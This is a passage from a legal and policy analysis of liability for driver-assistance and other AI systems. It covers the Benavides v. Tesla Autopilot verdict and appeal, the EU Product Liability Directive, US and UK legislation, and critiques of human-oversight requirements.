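The strongest argument was about geofencing. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was only for fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a country road with a stop sign at the end. Tesla therefore knew of the limit and left drivers to observe it. The Cadillac showed that a carmaker could enforce such a limit. Tesla replied that more than 70 other models with driver assistance had no geofencing, and that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver.

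The camera argument depends on the fact that a driver can keep his hands on the wheel without watching the road. According to Tesla, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, but he spent part of that time looking for his phone. Tesla treats the detection as proof that he was in control, though it also shows why a hands-on sensor is a poor measure of attention.

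The claimants had the weaker case on braking. Alan Moore, one of their experts, testified that the car had detected the hazards early enough that it, or McGee after an audible warning, could have avoided the crash or at least slowed down. Tesla answered that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which only collected data for developing future features and could not operate the brakes. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year. In the test most like the crash, a robot drove each car at night, at McGee's speed, towards the side of a black 2010 Tahoe behind road signs. According to Tesla, none of the cars could have avoided the crash. Judge Bloom admitted the night tests but excluded daytime tests in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, because they showed nothing about a broadside collision in the dark.

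### Whether the design caused the crash

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. The claimants' experts conceded that an attentive driver could have avoided it, and that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

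The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida nevertheless sent the question to the jury. An injury can have several legal causes, so the claimants only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing it. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. A jury could infer that the design had made him complacent, and that he would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had restricted where the system worked or monitored him better.

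This reasoning makes human-factors research a basis for liability. If decades of studies show that people stop watching a reliable machine, a driver's inattention is partly a foreseeable result of the design. That foreseeability doesn't excuse McGee, and research on drivers in general cannot establish what he would have done that evening. A jury can still find the developer liable despite that uncertainty, because the civil standard of proof requires only that the claim be more likely true than false.

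Judge Bloom dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because it required something to have gone wrong in making the particular car, and nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The claimants suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but she found no basis for this. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. This requirement seriously limits misrepresentation claims by bystanders, who are usually injured because somebody else believed the advertising.

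### Warnings that nobody read

A product with a sound design can still be defective if its warnings are inadequate. The claimant must show that the inadequate warnings caused the injury. A manufacturer does not have to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about, and Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road.

Judge Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that drivers should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Reasonable people could disagree about that, given what Tesla had told the public. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but he did not necessarily know how little it would do to avoid a collision if he failed to.

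She then considered the warnings. Messages on the display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention what could happen if they didn't. Under Florida law, that made them instructions rather than warnings, because a warning should point out a risk such as serious injury or death. The owner's manual did this repeatedly and clearly, but McGee had never read it. That would normally defeat the claim, since better wording cannot help someone who doesn't read the manual. However, the manual was electronic, and Cummings testified that drivers had difficulty reaching the warnings on the car's touchscreen. The claim could survive if a driver hadn't read them because of the manufacturer's choice of format.

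For developers of other systems, the ruling means that a complete list of limitations may be no defence if operators are unlikely to see it. This partly supports HFES's view of training. Moore proposed that the car explain each lockout to the driver and provide brief training, and that three forced lockouts disable the steering feature for a week. The judge excluded his separate opinion that Tesla had provided insufficient training, though she admitted most of the two experts' other evidence. Unfortunately, failure-to-warn claims also encourage companies to add more warnings, because that is the cheapest response.

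### An ignored safety recommendation as evidence

A non-binding recommendation can help a claimant show that a safer design was feasible, since an expert body is unlikely to recommend something impossible. It can also help show that the company knew about the danger, which matters particularly for punitive damages, the extra sum a court may award to punish a defendant. In Florida, these damages require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For a carmaker, the standard is a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter.

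After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged, but Tesla did not respond. The recommendation covered two of the three features at issue in *Benavides*. In June 2025, Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed the claim for punitive damages to go to trial, relying on the recommendation and evidence that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot. A Florida appeal court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case in February 2025. Judge Bloom distinguished that case because it was at an earlier stage, with much less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have done.

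A month later, the judge kept the NTSB's reports from the jury. According to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a summary of the ruling, federal law bars the use of these reports in any civil suit, including their factual sections and reports on other accidents. She admitted 211 crash reports from NHTSA, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible defect. Tesla later argued that the NTSB report, which was central to the claim for punitive damages, had "crumbled away at trial".

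Jurors may therefore never see the most authoritative recommendation. The bar does not cover statements by professional societies such as HFES, so an expert witness could cite one to support an opinion, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. HFES's statement came too late to show what Tesla knew when it built a car in 2019, but the research behind the statement could show this. A company that releases a system now without testing it on inattentive users will find it much harder to claim that nobody had told it to run such tests.

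### The verdict and what Tesla owes

The jury deliberated for about seven hours and returned its verdict on 1 August 2025. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's analysis, *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*, reports that jurors assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They valued the harm from Benavides Leon's death at $59 million and the harm from Angulo's injuries at $70 million.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
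|---|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | $59 million + $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | Added in full | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.57 million + $200 million | $242.57 million |

Comparative fault reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay by about $86 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the victims could not collect the rest from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them. The jury did not reduce the punitive damages, which make up more than 80% of the total, because they punish Tesla's own conduct. The judge had told jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources but not to ruin the company. The punitive award came to 0.02% of Tesla's value of about a trillion dollars.

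The punitive award is also the part most likely to change. Florida law generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that only its own share of the compensatory damages should be multiplied. The cap would then be $127.7 million and the total about $170 million. If a court multiplied the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award would stand. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also claims a pre-trial agreement imposes the same three-to-one limit.

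In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and reports that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and the appeal was pending on 9 July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), dated that day, supports Tesla and argues that the judgment will deter companies from adding safety features.

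### What one verdict and several settlements leave undecided

*Benavides* was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, but an earlier jury had sided with Tesla. The driver in the earlier case had been drinking and was suing as a victim, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Jurors may well be more willing to blame a manufacturer when the injured person was only standing by the road. If so, liability protects bystanders better than it protects the operators whom HFES wanted to shield from blame.

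Tesla has settled other cases, including a suit over a 2019 crash in California that killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado, which it settled in September 2025, weeks after the *Benavides* verdict. A settlement spares a family a trial and years of appeals, but it also ends the case before a court decides whether the design was defective or how to divide the fault. If the terms are confidential, other developers can't tell what the claim was worth.

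The *Benavides* verdict gives engineers little guidance either, because juries don't give reasons for their verdicts. Carmakers know that these jurors found Autopilot defective, but not whether a camera alone or geofencing alone would have satisfied them. Another jury could reach the opposite conclusion about the same car. An appeal decision would carry more weight, but a federal court's reading of Florida product law doesn't bind Florida's own courts, let alone those of other states.

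### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability directive under which lawyers disputed whether software on its own was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, and its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems. A company that develops an AI system is therefore liable as a manufacturer, as is one that supplies a defective component for someone else's product. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

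The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, and any recall. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as safety alerts are, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so.

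The directive also changes the date as of which a court judges the product. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected digital service within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that weakens an alert three years after sale is as liable as one that sold the product with a weak alert.

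The directive also helps claimants get evidence. In *Benavides*, the two sides fought over how Tesla had handled the data from McGee's car. Tesla stresses that the judge found no bad faith and complains that the jury heard about the dispute anyway. American claimants can at least demand extensive documents before trial, which many European legal systems have never allowed. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. It may also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which helps when the evidence is a log of sensor readings.

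A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A further presumption covers technically complex products. If claimants would still face excessive difficulty proving their case despite disclosure, they need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

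Manufacturers keep some defences, including one for defects that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed. Member states may restrict this defence, and it would be hard to use for a problem as well documented as automation bias.

Unlike Florida law, the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the harm, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the third party. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award. On the facts the Miami jury found, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo could have claimed all of their compensation from Tesla and left Tesla to seek a contribution from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so at the jury's valuation of their losses, Tesla would have owed $129 million instead of $242.57 million. In practice it would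 have owed much less, because European courts award far smaller sums for pain and grief.

### A car that fails to warn its driver

Suppose a manufacturer sells a Level 2 car in the EU in 2027. Its driver-monitoring camera misreads some sunglasses and wrongly registers the driver as watching the road. The driver reads messages for nine seconds with both hands on the wheel, and the car hits a cyclist without having sounded a warning.

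The cyclist has no access to the car's data, but the driver admits to reading and recalls no alarm. The driver's account should make the claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure of the camera log and any earlier complaints about sunglasses. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.

If the manufacturer complies and the log shows that the car gave no warning, the car has missed the five-second limit in UN Regulation 171, which the EU applies when approving vehicles. That breach should trigger the presumption of a defect. The court could also presume causation, because hitting something ahead is the typical result of a driver not looking. The manufacturer could not reduce the award by blaming the driver, but it could try to show that a warning would have made no difference, perhaps because the cyclist swerved into the car's path half a second before impact.

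If the camera had worked properly until an update in 2029, the result would be the same, because the manufacturer controlled the update.

The claim is harder if the driver looked away for only four seconds. No warning was due, so the cyclist cannot rely on a breach. Compliance is not a complete defence, because the regulation sets the latest time for a warning and allows an earlier one. But the cyclist would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect an earlier warning, or that a defect is likely but the technology is too complex for the cyclist to prove it. The manufacturer would reply that regulators had considered when a warning should come and chosen five seconds.

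Liability under the directive is therefore easiest to establish where a binding rule already exists. The rule helps the claimant most when it is precise enough to measure the product against, because a general duty leaves more to dispute. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a patient harmed by diagnostic software could argue that the software breached the duty to enable effective oversight and that the court should presume a defect. The two sides would then dispute what "effective" means, as they would before a regulator.

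### When the directive takes effect

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so claims over most cars and medical software now in use will remain under the 1985 rules for years.

If a country misses the deadline, a cyclist there would have to rely on existing national law, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a presumption that contradicts national law. The cyclist might be able to sue the state for the loss its delay caused, but that is a poor substitute for a claim against the manufacturer.

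### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't compensate someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program, although the AI Act treats such programs as high-risk. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it doesn't cover a hospital that assigns one tired nurse to monitor six systems, unless the hospital has substantially modified the product.

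The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to deal with such cases. It would have left national law to define fault and the kinds of harm that qualify for compensation, but made fault easier to prove when AI was involved. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before a claimant sued. If a defendant in a damages claim refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

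The proposal also addressed the difficulty of tracing an AI system's output to somebody's mistake. A claimant would have had to prove the defendant's fault and show that the output, or the failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would then have presumed that it did. The listed faults included a developer designing a high-risk system that did not allow effective human oversight, and a deployer failing to use or monitor such a system according to its instructions.

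A hospital that ignored an instruction to have a radiologist read every scan could therefore have faced this presumption, and so could a developer whose interface made effective checking impossible. The proposal would have tied the AI Act's oversight duties to compensation more directly than the Product Liability Directive does, and would have covered both parties who share those duties. It was still a modest measure, because claimants would have had to prove fault and defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

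In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Critics had argued that the proposal was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, opposed the withdrawal. Claims against deployers now depend on each country's own fault rules, with no common presumption to help the claimant. A patient whose hospital left nobody free to check the software may therefore have a stronger claim in one member state than in another.

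## The case for operator responsibility and limits on developer liability

In the last seconds before an accident, the operator is usually best able to prevent it. The developer finished its design months or years earlier and cannot see a driver drop a phone. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, neither side in *Benavides* disputed that the driver, George McGee, was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the final five seconds. People who favour operator responsibility conclude that the person who can stop misuse should pay for it. A driver who expects the carmaker to pay also has less reason to watch the road.

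They also argue that open-ended liability distorts what companies build. Suppose a driver-assistance feature prevents 100 deaths a year but contributes to ten others because some drivers relax too much. The 100 survivors never learn that the feature saved them and pay its maker nothing extra, while the families of the ten who died can sue. If the damages exceed the profit on the feature, the company will withdraw it, and a net 90 more people will die each year.

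The argument is strongest when the operator knew the limit, could easily have respected it, and ignored it for convenience. It doesn't cover pilots who had never heard of MCAS. Most American states already apply it to operators who sue for their own injuries, by denying damages to a claimant who is mainly to blame. Florida adopted that rule in 2023, so a driver there who was 67% at fault for a new crash, as McGee was for his, would recover nothing. The main dispute is over bystanders, who did nothing wrong and whom the driver often can't afford to compensate.

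On 9 July 2026, Tesla's supporters filed three briefs with the appeal court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed one with the American Tort Reform Association, NetChoice (which represents online businesses) and a trade association of property insurers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, addressed only punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed the third. They mainly argue, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society.

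### What a 2019 car needed

The Chamber and its allies argue that the three features missing from McGee's car (geofencing, camera monitoring and braking for hazards outside the lane) were neither customary nor widely available in 2019. They warn that jurors judge with hindsight, especially where technology changes quickly. For example, the three-point seat belt dates from 1959, and by 1968 seat belts were compulsory in new cars nationwide, so a juror in 1968 might easily have thought a 1960 car without them defective.

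New features also have drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. The Chamber would leave such choices to engineers and safety regulators.

In the district court, the claimants cited Cadillac's geofencing and the NTSB's recommendation to argue that it was feasible to limit where Autopilot works. They denied demanding a perfect car and said Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly one".

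Tesla's supporters take "the state of the art" to mean what most carmakers did, while the claimants take it to mean what a carmaker could have done. Florida's statute refers to scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture, which favours the claimants on geofencing and cameras, since some 2019 cars had them. Tesla has the stronger argument on braking, because the claimants identified no car that would have stopped.

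The Chamber's best point is that the claimants' theory could discourage driver assistance. The claimants argued that a car with Autopilot needs these three features, not that every car does, so Tesla might have reduced its exposure by selling a car with no driver assistance at all. But under the claimants' theory, the extra features were meant to control complacency that Autopilot itself created. Similarly, a chainsaw needs a guard that a handsaw doesn't, and requiring the guard doesn't penalize the invention of the chainsaw.

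That answer is harder to accept if Autopilot saves many lives overall. The Washington Legal Foundation cites a National Safety Council finding that driver-assistance systems are associated with fewer crashes and insurance claims. But this category includes automatic emergency braking, which has a good record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation (continuous help with steering and speed) prevents crashes. The foundation also quotes NHTSA's figure that human error is the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes. The research behind that figure assigned drivers the last failure in a chain of events, and NHTSA cautioned against reading this as the cause of the crash. Deterring companies from fitting emergency braking would probably lead to more deaths, but the evidence that deterring Autopilot would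 do so is much weaker.

### Obvious risks

The Chamber's brief cites two cases to show how far the exception for obvious dangers extends. In one, a driver released the emergency brake with the engine running and the car in gear. In the other, a worker stood on top of a nine-foot piece of equipment that was not built as a platform. Courts held that neither manufacturer had to warn of the danger. The Chamber argues that if McGee's car had lacked Autopilot, nobody would have expected Tesla to tell him that speeding through a stop sign while looking at the floor could kill someone. It adds that a warning for every commonplace risk would teach people to ignore warnings altogether, and few human-factors researchers would disagree.

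The claimants replied that Tesla's marketing had made the danger less obvious. A Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard any of Musk's statements, but this isn't decisive, because the test for an obvious danger is what a reasonable person would have understood.

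McGee's knowledge is a separate defence, and his testimony helps both sides. He accepted that the car would not detect or stop for signs and traffic lights, but said he expected it to stop for a parked car, which it didn't. He therefore knew about only one of the two failures that led to the death of Naibel Benavides Leon. A developer that wants to rely on an operator's knowledge has reason to check that the operator knows about the particular failure, because a general acceptance of responsibility can leave that open to dispute.

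### The driver's foot on the accelerator

The Chamber says McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car, but the facts before the trial judge were less clear. McGee had overridden the 45 mph limit on his cruise control. But both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the accelerator by up to 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also switched off automatic emergency braking. That system and the collision warning could both operate at speeds up to 90 mph, and neither activated.

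A crash in Texas is a clearer case of override. The driver of a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. It is hard to argue that a car should resist an unambiguous command from its driver, who may be escaping danger. McGee's car kept steering while he controlled the speed, which leaves more room for confusion about who will brake.

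Tesla's supporters argue that even if the design contributed to the crash, McGee's recklessness broke the chain of causation. The Washington Legal Foundation cites cases in which courts refused to hold Apple liable for a driver distracted by an iPhone, or General Motors liable for advertising a car's speed. The claimants answered that a manufacturer must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They argued that a driver's conduct relieves the manufacturer of liability only if it is "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre", and that dropping a phone is common. The comparison with Apple is also imperfect, because Tesla's system, unlike a phone, can steer the car.

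In August 2025, Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. That strategy had worked in an earlier California trial, where, as Fortune (2023) reported, Tesla argued there was no evidence the driver had switched Autopilot on.

### Limits on punitive damages

The Washington Legal Foundation argues that punitive damages are unavailable in a strict-liability case if the manufacturer complied with industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was not the party mainly responsible. It claims Tesla meets all three conditions. Strict liability requires no fault, so the foundation fears that jurors will punish a company for a defect alone. The *Benavides* jury made no specific findings about Tesla's state of mind.

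Compliance is the weakest of the three conditions here because the main industry standard, SAE International's description of the levels of automation, imposes no requirements. The foundation cites Tesla's studies of driver engagement and its improvements to the warnings as efforts to reduce risk, while the claimants cite the 23 lockouts that Tesla recorded without restricting McGee's use of the system. The third condition seems wrong in principle, since a company can behave very badly and still be a minor cause of a particular accident. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life" for the sake of product development and profit (Fortune, 2025).

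The foundation is more persuasive about precedent. Judge Bloom declined to follow *Tesla v. Banner*, the Florida appeal decision against punitive damages, because that case had been at an earlier stage. The foundation responds that the claimant in *Banner* had asked for punitive damages only after the exchange of evidence was complete. If so, the two cases differ less in this respect than the judge suggested.

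All three briefs ask the court to reduce the punitive award if it won't throw it out. Judge Bloom calculated Florida's three-to-one cap on punitive damages from the full compensation, but Tesla's supporters repeat its argument that only the company's own share should count. In the Chamber's example, a defendant that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would pay $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much. The Chamber and the foundation also cite a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that compared punitive damages with the reduced award. This is probably their strongest argument. The claimants could have tried to escape the cap by proving that Tesla acted solely for unreasonable financial gain, but the foundation says they gave up that option at a hearing.

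The US Constitution may set a lower cap on punitive damages. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for comparable conduct. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages should perhaps be no higher.

| What the appeal court might decide | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
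|---|---|---|
| Uphold the judgment | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Apply the cap to Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit punitive damages to Tesla's share of compensation | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Remove punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |
| Find Tesla not liable | None | None |

The Chamber compares the jury's award with the federal maximum penalties of $21,000 per vehicle and $105 million for a related series of violations. The award is about twice the second figure, which is not absurd for a company of Tesla's size. On reprehensibility, the Chamber denies any trickery or deceit. According to Electrek, Tesla denied the existence of crash data that an outside researcher later recovered, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for deliberate violations. The jury was punishing what Tesla did before the crash, but the sanctions make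 the company a poor example of an innovator surprised by an unpredictable law. Electrek (2026) also reports that before the trial Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, which would have limited its exposure.

### Florida's failed bill and defences for compliance

A legislature can limit liability more reliably than an appeals court can. Florida's Senate Bill 1616, which Senator Tom Leek filed for the 2026 session, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but a senator can file it again. According to Electrek, one of Tesla's lobbying firms recently began lobbying in Florida on liability for driver assistance.

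A narrower approach is to protect companies that have met a recognized standard. Florida law already presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with a mandatory government safety standard meant to prevent that kind of harm. The injured person can try to rebut the presumption. In 2019 no federal standard governed driver monitoring or geofencing, so Tesla had no such standard to meet. If the United States adopted limits like those in UN Regulation 171, a carmaker that met them would gain this presumption in Florida.

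Some states also reward companies for following voluntary frameworks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with the risk-management framework for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar recognized framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so this defence doesn't stop an injured person from suing under ordinary product law. A 2018 Ohio law on data breaches goes further, giving a business a defence against tort claims that poor security caused a breach if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognized framework.

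Applying Ohio's model to safety-critical AI would be risky. NIST's framework describes how organizations can identify and manage risks, but it sets no minimum standard for how well a person must supervise the system. A developer could follow it without testing how well a tired operator does this, and an injured person would then lose a claim that might have exposed the omission. A defence makes more sense when it depends on a specific result, such as performance in the trials with representative users that HFES recommends.

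Congress can override state liability law but has mostly chosen not to for cars. But the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a federal standard could bar a lawsuit over a missing airbag, because the regulator had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. A future standard that offered a choice of driver-monitoring methods might have the same effect.

Some federal policymakers have sought a broader override of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft legislation overriding them. The order did not itself override any state law, because a president cannot repeal a state's statutes or tort law.

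### The RISE Act and the physician as intermediary

The case for operator responsibility is usually stronger for professionals than for drivers. A doctor has years of training, a licence that can be revoked, insurance, and a duty to exercise independent judgement. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when such professionals use their products to serve clients.

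To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish the main instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a model card describing how the system was trained and evaluated. The developer would also have to document known failures and suitable uses, and update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new way the system fails. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

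The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do nearly the opposite by creating a federal product-liability claim against AI developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. The bill faces the same deadline.

The RISE Act resembles the learned intermediary doctrine, an older rule for prescription drugs. Under that doctrine, a drug company generally has to warn the prescribing doctor rather than the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, can compare the drug with alternatives, and decides what to tell the patient. A company that adequately warns the doctor has done its duty, even if the doctor never passes the warning on.

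The doctor's knowledge can also break the chain of causation when the warning is poor. In *Felix v. Hoffmann-LaRoche* (1989), a mother had taken the acne drug Accutane during pregnancy, and her child was born with severe defects and died. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because the warning was clear and the doctor already knew that the drug could cause birth defects, so a better warning would not have changed the doctor's decision.

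This reasoning also applies to some medical software. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidneys are working poorly, and displays the test result and the formula. The doctor can check both. If the test result belongs to another patient and the doctor approves the dose without checking it, it is fair to hold the doctor responsible.

Now suppose the program gives a patient a 4% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without showing its reasons. The developer may disclose in the documentation that the program misses one case in ten. The doctor then knows to be cautious in general, but not whether this patient is one of the missed cases. A drug warning works because the doctor can connect a known risk to something observable, such as a pregnancy. If the doctor can't make that connection, the developer has passed on responsibility without the knowledge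 needed to exercise it. The doctor must still examine the patient, and a doctor who ignores a high fever because of a low score deserves some of the blame.

Congress recognized this distinction in 2016, when it exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The exemption concerns regulation rather than liability, but the RISE Act could use the same condition. A developer that published a model card would then be protected only if the professional could also review the basis for the individual recommendation.

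The bill would also protect developers more broadly than the old doctrine, which mainly concerns warnings and so often still lets a patient claim that the design was defective. Under the RISE Act, a developer that met the publication requirements could avoid liability for a confusing screen that caused a competent doctor to select the wrong patient. If automation bias affects experts as well as novices, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, a doctor's medical licence does not justify giving developers that much protection.

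### The statutory line in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids much of the argument about shared blame by specifying when responsibility shifts away from the driver. It applies only to vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving, which must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring them. A British driver using a system like McGee's would therefore remain fully responsible.

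In an authorized car, the person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, this person is generally immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company that obtained the authorization answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend the authorization. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, including insuring the car and making sure child passengers wear seat belts.

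The immunity lasts until the user takes control or the period allowed by a takeover request expires. A user who keeps watching a film after a request is still immune during that period but becomes responsible for the driving when it ends. The Act makes this fairer by requiring the car to issue a request the user can perceive, allow enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The Act thus requires both an alert and a safe state before it holds the operator responsible, which is close to what HFES recommends.

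Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for injuries that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims don't have to wait for anyone to settle who was at fault. In the Miami case, the victims had to prove a defect, and they are still waiting for the appeal more than seven years after the crash.

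The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead drivers into thinking they do not need to monitor it when they do. A company that told buyers they could stop monitoring the car would therefore find it harder to blame them for doing so.

The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so its hardest cases are still ahead. Detailed rules and individual authorizations must settle how long the takeover period should be, and a court may have to decide whether a user who was asleep or did not hear the alarm could have perceived the request. The Act also does not change the legal position of drivers of supervised cars, which are by far the more common kind. These drivers have no period of immunity and no guaranteed notice before they must take over.

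## The case against relying on a human overseer

Holding operators responsible is fair only if they can do the job. Sceptics of human oversight think operators often can't, and that a law requiring an overseer can then do harm in two ways. It can make a system that isn't safe enough to run alone look acceptable, because somebody is supposed to catch its mistakes. And when that person misses one, they are easy to blame, although they usually had no say in the system's design, the staffing or the decision to use it.

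### Green's critique of oversight policies

The fullest version of this argument concerns public administration. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on algorithms such as the risk scores that judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 relied on the discretion of the official using the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

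Green first objects that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what human oversight policies expect. They are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice. The task is also hard because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the predictions.

The other objection is that a human check lets institutions avoid asking whether the algorithm is good enough. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and then it has to be reliable enough to justify those changes. The court relied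 on the judge's discretion and so avoided deciding whether the score was that reliable.

Human oversight also shifts blame from the AI system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The technology companies also blamed the police.

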